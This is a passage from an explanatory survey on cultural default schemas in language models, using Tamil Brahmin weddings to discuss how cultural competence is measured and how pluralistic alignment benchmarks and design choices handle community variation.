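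Better sampling would fix several of these faults, but it would not answer the review's main objection, which AlKhamissi and colleagues trace through the history of anthropology in a 2025 preprint. Franz Boas rejected the idea that a culture is a list of traits. Clifford Geertz argued that researchers must interpret what actions mean to the people involved, and the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that people create these meanings as they interact. Later anthropologists added that writing about a culture helps to construct it. On this view, an entry reading "Kashi Yatra" leaves out most of what matters, such as whether the father pleads seriously or as a joke, and who takes offence if the family skips the ritual.

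Oh and colleagues apply this view to language models. Emails to a superior in Korea often open with a remark about the season or the weather. A chatbot that replies "Good question!" in correct Korean can still sound awkward, because the phrase follows English habits of conversation. One Korean user felt a bit offended when ChatGPT stopped using polite speech. A quiz about Korean customs would not detect these problems. Oh and colleagues also argue that fixed reference answers penalise valid variation, and that people from different cultures use rating scales differently. For example, Chinese and Japanese raters prefer the midpoint more than Americans do.

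This is a strong argument against calling a model culturally competent because it passed a quiz, but a much weaker one against a limited claim about one practice, one community and one date. For example, a study might claim that, in 2026, a model asked to describe Iyer weddings in Chennai included more northern customs than Iyers there did when given the same request. Describing a wedding to a stranger is itself a situation in which people express their culture, and here the model and the community members are both in that situation. The members' descriptions give a range of acceptable answers, and consensus analysis can show that no shared schema exists. Families may disagree about whether the father's pleading is comic, but a description that replaces the whole scene with the groom arriving on a horse is still inaccurate.

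A coding sheet that lists the elements of a Tamil wedding can't capture tone or occasion. A description could include every element and still read like a set of instructions, whereas a member of the community would have made the Kashi Yatra funny. A bride planning her own wedding, a caterer and a schoolchild would also need different descriptions, and the model may fall back on a majority-culture default for one but not another. Researchers can test several such requests and have members comment freely before they use the coding sheet. They would learn more about how the model handles those requests, but they wouldn't have measured its grasp of Tamil culture.

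### What a study should report

A claim that a model defaults to a dominant schema is believable only if the study reports:

- the practice, community, place and period, and the exact version of the model;
- how the researchers recruited informants, how many took part, and where subgroups differed;
- who wrote the questions, in which language, and how many informants rejected them;
- evidence that the informants share a schema, including the parts on which they don't;
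- intrusions and omissions in members' descriptions as well as the model's, with intervals;
- results for every wording, language and option order, with refusals and blank answers counted separately;
- which prompts, element lists and comparisons the researchers fixed in advance;
- how well the scorers agreed and, for a judge model, how often it missed intrusions and omissions that members of this community noticed;
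- the model's results on the dominant culture's own practice and on direct questions about the local one, to test for vagueness and missing knowledge.

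## What cultural defaults mean for pluralistic alignment

A developer who learns that a model adds a sangeet to descriptions of Tamil Brahmin weddings still has to decide what the model should do instead. Researchers discuss such choices as part of pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with differing values and ways of life. Most of their work concerns opinions, but a default schema distorts the description of a custom, and people's opinion of a custom depends on what they think it is.

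### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed the vocabulary that much of the later work uses. They define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
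- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a particular perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought, when the prompt specifies one.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Asked "Should a father give his daughter away at her wedding?", an Overton-pluralistic model sets out the cases for keeping, changing and dropping the custom. A steerable model can answer as an orthodox priest or a feminist critic would. If 60% of a population favours keeping the custom, a distributionally pluralistic model favours keeping it in 60% of its answers.

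To measure Overton pluralism, researchers compare the views in a response with the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, recommend two scores:

coverage = supported views that the model gives / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model gives / all views that the model gives

Evaluations of pluralism need to check both how many views a response covers and whether people actually hold them, since a model can raise its coverage by listing views that nobody holds. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks that measure coverage. OvertonBench uses human judgements to score how many viewpoints a response represents, while PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions and has a model check which ones a response expresses. Covering many views also differs from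 sounding neutral. A response such as "Every family does it differently" sounds neutral but describes no particular view. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench scores and political neutrality.

To test steerability, Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether naming a group brings the model's answers closer to that group's real answers. Tests of distributional pluralism mostly use surveys. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's share and the population's share for each answer.

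Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism each addressed and by whose answers served as the standard, counting some papers more than once.

| | A population as a whole | Countries or regions | Subgroups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The survey may not be exhaustive, but the two zeros in the top row show that none of its papers tested whether the range of views a model presents matches the range found in a particular country or community.

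### How a default undermines each form

Suppose a woman in Chennai asks a chatbot whether her father should give her away. The chatbot's answer is that he could walk her down the aisle, both parents could, or she could walk alone. All three options are reasonable for a white wedding. But at a Tamil Brahmin wedding, the bride sits on her father's lap while her mother pours water. People holding such a wedding might want to keep that rite, have the bride sit beside her father, have both families give the couple to each other, or leave the rite out.

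A generous scorer could match "walk alone" with "leave the rite out", which would give the model a coverage of 1/4 and a validity of 1/3. The same answer could score 100% on both measures against a list of views collected from Americans. The model offered a range of views, but all of them came from one schema.

More elaborate systems can have the same problem. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas the earlier Modular Pluralism system merges answers from several community-specific models. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting of these community models can recover a perspective that none of them contains.

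Steering can fail by changing little besides the model's vocabulary. The invented results below are for a model that has learned the Tamil words but not the ceremony. The last column shows how much closer the model gets to the members' figure when the prompt names the community.

| Descriptions that | "an Indian wedding" | "a Tamil Brahmin wedding" | Members | Reduction in distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
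| Use Tamil names for the rites | 5% | 90% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Open with the Kashi Yatra | 5% | 15% | 75% | 0.10 |

A researcher who scored only the words would conclude that the model can be steered almost perfectly. Rettberg and Wigers found a similar problem in stories that had Norwegian fjords but the same plot as stories for other countries.

A default also narrows the distribution of a model's answers. If 30% of members mention a sangeet and a model mentions one every time, the total variation distance between the members' answers and the model's is 0.7 on this detail. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism, which fits the later finding that fine-tuning turns a model's preferences into regular defaults.

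The choice of population matters at least as much as the narrowing. A model whose wedding descriptions perfectly matched those given by Indians in general would be distributionally pluralistic, but it would still give a Tamil Brahmin user the national script most of the time.

A model can match a population's average and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that can be adapted to weddings. Suppose 80% of Iyers and 20% of Iyengars perform a certain rite, and a model reverses the figures. If the groups are equal in size, the true average and the model's average are both 50%. The distance between the model's figures and the true ones is zero for the combined population but 0.6 for each group.

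### Before anyone gives an opinion

Developers usually learn what people want by showing them several responses and asking which is best. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether these responses are varied enough for this to work. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four responses to each. One was balanced, two took opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular, and the fourth was a model's ordinary answer.

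People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, a position that matched only 41% of people's scores. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses contained at least one that expressed traditional values.

Some of the variation among people is noise. Each person saw only about seven requests for each dimension, so people choosing at random would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores were averaged over all the requests, which alone would make them vary less. But noise can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

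Zhang and colleagues found large consequences for training. They had a judge model pick whichever response better expressed a given value, then fine-tuned other models on those choices. When the candidate responses were generated in the usual way, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers then told a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Traditional values now appeared in 60% of sets, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned about other values but didn't express them by default.

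The same thing can happen with a wedding. In the invented figures used earlier, the Kashi Yatra appeared in 5% of a model's descriptions of "an Indian wedding". The chance that at least one of four descriptions includes it is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

In the other 81% of sets, a rater from Chennai can't choose a description of a Tamil Brahmin wedding because there isn't one. The rater chooses the best-written description, perhaps one with a sangeet, and the developer's data then record a Tamil Brahmin's preference for a wedding with a sangeet. Asking for diverse values might not help, because a model could respond with religious, secular, lavish and cheap versions of a white wedding, so the request has to be for different scripts.

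Discussion doesn't solve this either. Suppose a developer asks a panel whether a model should call the gift of the bride at a Tamil Brahmin wedding sexist. If the panel reads a description in which the father walks his daughter down an aisle, its members may reach a thoughtful agreement about a rite that no Tamil Brahmin family performs. Panellists from elsewhere wouldn't notice the mistake. A sensible precaution is to have community members correct the description before anyone rates or debates it.

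### Suggestions that change what people write

A default can also affect people's own accounts of their customs. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then write an email asking their boss for leave. They randomly gave some participants inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which the writer could accept with one key. The first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

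| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program identifies the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program identifies the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

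The emails provide the clearest evidence that the two groups' writing converged. When people wrote with suggestions, the program scored barely above the 55% it would have gotten by always guessing "Indian". Since the emails named no dishes or festivals, the suggestions must have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

The evidence that people changed their choices is much weaker. If three of the 60 Indians would have chosen sushi anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the group with suggestions 21% of the time. Chance could also easily explain the differences for public figures and Christmas.

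Agarwal and colleagues argue that the convergence was mainly towards American writing. Suggestions made Indians' texts more like those Americans wrote unaided (effect size 0.22). The reverse effect was smaller (0.12). But the Indians took 53% of their text from the suggestions and the Americans 42%. People who accept more suggestions will drift further towards the model's style, so part of the difference may come from the Indians' heavier use of them.

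The most relevant result for descriptions of customs is in the essays themselves. An Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but finished with family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same loss of detail in other essays. However, they compared different writers, and some people who celebrate Diwali don't worship at all.

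A study could measure the effect more precisely by randomly assigning Tamil Brahmins to describe a wedding with or without suggestions, then scoring both sets of descriptions for local coverage and intrusions. If the suggestions lowered coverage, published accounts would gradually lose details that later models or researchers would need.

### Whose values the models choose

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas on subjects such as family, work and education. A typical dilemma might be how a family should share responsibilities. Each came with ten one-sentence answers, one for each cultural cluster in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The models didn't see which cluster an answer represented.

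Equal treatment would give each cluster 10% of the choices. The Nordic answers got 20.2%, and every model chose them most often. Germanic Europe got 12.4%, Sub-Saharan Africa 11.5% and the English-speaking cluster 11.3%. The Middle East and North Africa got 5.8% and Eastern Europe 5.6%. The order of the options made little difference.

OpenAI's o3 wrote all the answers, so the benchmark shows which of o3's answers other models prefer. Reviewers checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster, but nobody asked people from the ten clusters to choose between the answers. If Egyptians and Poles also picked the "Nordic" answers most often, the most likely explanation would be that o3 gave the Nordic cluster the most agreeable advice. Rahman and Salam describe the models' outlook as centred on the West, but Sub-Saharan Africa came third, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

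Survey results also point towards northern Europe, at least for one model. In CCD-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, chose the Nordic answer 30.6% of the time, more often than any other model. Its answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77.

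On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of averages for all 90 countries surveyed. For example, it rated the acceptability of homosexuality 10, the highest possible rating, while national averages ran from 1.12 to 9.02. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a country can average 10 only if everyone in it says 10, so any individual who answers 10 is also outside the range. But no country's answers are as uniform as Claude's, which were the same all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. This uniformity is a failure of distributional pluralism, whichever country Claude's answers are closest to.

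The same questions, rewritten as requests for advice, were used to test whether Claude would adapt to a user who opened with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of a country. Naming a country changed the position implied by the advice in only 138 of 545 comparisons, moving it towards that country's average in 83 and away from it in 55. One short sentence is a weak cue, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that stating the country made a large difference to advice, so the result may depend heavily on the questions and the wording.

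A developer might also want a model to give the same advice everywhere on some questions of value. The survey asks whether parents may beat their children, for example, and there is a respectable case for answering that the same way in every country. There is no comparable reason to describe a Tamil groom as riding a horse to his wedding. That description applies a default schema to the wrong community and is inaccurate, so a developer can't defend it as a matter of principle the way they might defend a default value.

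The two kinds of default can also come from different countries. In DiSCo, which asked about everyday customs, models favoured British and American answers. A developer who used CCD-Bench to predict which foreign customs would appear in a model's description of a Tamil wedding would look for Swedish ones instead.

### Members who disagree with the norm

People don't always want to do what is customary where they live. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a benchmark built around such conflicts. In one scenario, a guest at an Indian meal wants to eat while the food is hot but knows that the custom is to wait for the host to begin. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The researchers varied the country, age and sex of the two people involved, and which of them wanted to depart from the norm.

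The six main models differed widely. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often, while Mistral nearly always chose the norm, even when both people wanted to ignore it. On average, the models allowed people from the country where the scenario took place less freedom than they allowed foreigners.

Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. The models are therefore strictest with locals, who are the most likely to see the norm as debatable.

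That contrast needs some caution. Agreement here means the share of people who chose the more popular option, which is misleadingly high in small groups. When opinion is evenly divided, average agreement is 75% in groups of three and 66% in groups of seven, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were similar in size. The sample size is also unclear. If 200 people each answered two questions on each of seven scenarios, they would produce 2,800 judgements, but the paper reports 4,098.

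Some of the disagreement may concern the norm itself. PACT takes its norms from two existing datasets, one of them based on Wikipedia, and assigns each norm to a country. An Indian participant who rejects a norm assigned to India may be a nonconformist, or may come from a region where nobody follows it. To tell which, researchers would first have to ask whether the norm exists where the participant lives.

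Models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divide people. The best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Telling a model to answer as a person of a given country, age and sex brought the rates at which OLMo and Qwen allowed the preference closer to people's, but moved DeepSeek's further away. Borah and colleagues conclude that evaluations should report the distribution of people's answers as well as the majority's choice.

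### What the default should be

Researchers disagree about how a model should behave when the relevant culture is unclear. A useful test case is an Iyer woman in Chennai who asks a chatbot to draft her wedding programme. She wants the thali and the seven steps but doesn't want her father to give her away.

On one view, the model should adapt to the user's community. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model that keeps too rigidly to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. If the bride says that she is an Iyer, an adaptive model will describe the Kashi Yatra, the swing and the rest, including the seat on her father's lap. She needs an accurate account of the rite to know what she would be leaving out, who else takes part and what the priest will expect in its place.

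The danger is that the model will treat the usual ceremony as a recommendation. If a woman planning an Iyer wedding explains why she objects to the gift of the bride, and the model still urges her to keep the rite because Iyers do, it has adapted to the majority instead of to her. A better adaptation would reflect disagreements within the community. If a fifth of recent Iyer weddings left out the rite, the model should be able to tell her.

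Another approach is to keep a common default for everyone and ask users what they want. This treats users alike and avoids assumptions about who they are. A single question would establish which traditions the bride wants. But until she answers, the default still has to include some traditions. If the default is a white wedding, her father will walk her down the aisle, which is another culture's version of the idea she objects to.

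Answering also takes more work for some users than others, because couples whose weddings match the default never have to correct it. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this kind of extra work and found that Indians modified suggestions in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. With 144 and 116 tasks, the gap could easily be chance. Their experiment does show that some products leave no time for questions, since an autocomplete tool has to suggest the next few words within a second or so.

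Rahman and Salam suggest a variation in which the model sets out several options, states the values behind each and lets the user decide. This would suit the bride if the options included an Iyer wedding without the gift. If the options were labelled "traditional Tamil" and "modern Western", she would appear to be leaving her culture when she only wants to change one part of the ceremony.

A third group of arguments is against guessing a user's identity. Sorensen and colleagues note that steering by broad attributes risks stereotyping people and "flattening" their views. A Tamil name and a Chennai address don't show whether a woman wants her father to give her away at her wedding. Wu and Bodhwani's proposal to include questions on which groups hardly differ is a good check. For example, if a model gives Tamil and Punjabi users different advice on hiring chairs, the advice reflects a cultural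 difference that doesn't exist.

Refusing to guess protects the bride from the assumption that she wants every Iyer custom. But it doesn't make the draft neutral, because a model that ignores her community will fill the gaps from its default script. The rule works only if the model then asks or leaves the detail open. It also shouldn't stop the model from using what she has said, such as "my Iyer wedding", since that requires no guess.

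In *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, Mwesigwa (2025) objects to how researchers usually frame the problem. Mwesigwa uses "softmaxing" to mean flattening culture into its most common expressions, after the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for possible next words into probabilities. The metaphor doesn't fully explain the flattening, because Parikh found that models' answers were far more concentrated than general word frequencies would predict.

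Mwesigwa's main proposal, which doesn't depend on the metaphor, argues that evaluations should begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", because any fixed list of a people's traits risks stereotyping them. The paper also draws on the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people could not communicate across cultures without some universals. On this view, researchers should study how these universals relate to what is particular to each culture.

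This suits the bride better than a rule of always or never adapting to local culture. Culture is irrelevant when she asks how many tables 200 guests need, but essential when she asks how long to leave between the tying of the thali and lunch. When she asks whether to refuse the gift, she can learn from the local schema what her relatives will expect, but not what she should want.

Mwesigwa gives no procedure for deciding when culture matters. A researcher could develop one by showing community members a set of requests about a wedding and asking which answers would have to change if the wedding were Punjabi.

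The bride's request also suggests an experiment that would be useful under any of these positions. A researcher asks a model for an Iyer wedding programme, then adds, "I don't want my father to give me away." Suppose the first draft contains five local elements, including the bride sitting on her father's lap. A good revision removes that one, adjusts whatever depends on it and keeps the other four. If the model also drops the Kashi Yatra and the swing, then adds vows and an exchange of rings, it has treated one objection as a rejection of the whole culture. As a baseline, the researcher would ask Iyers to revise the same programme.
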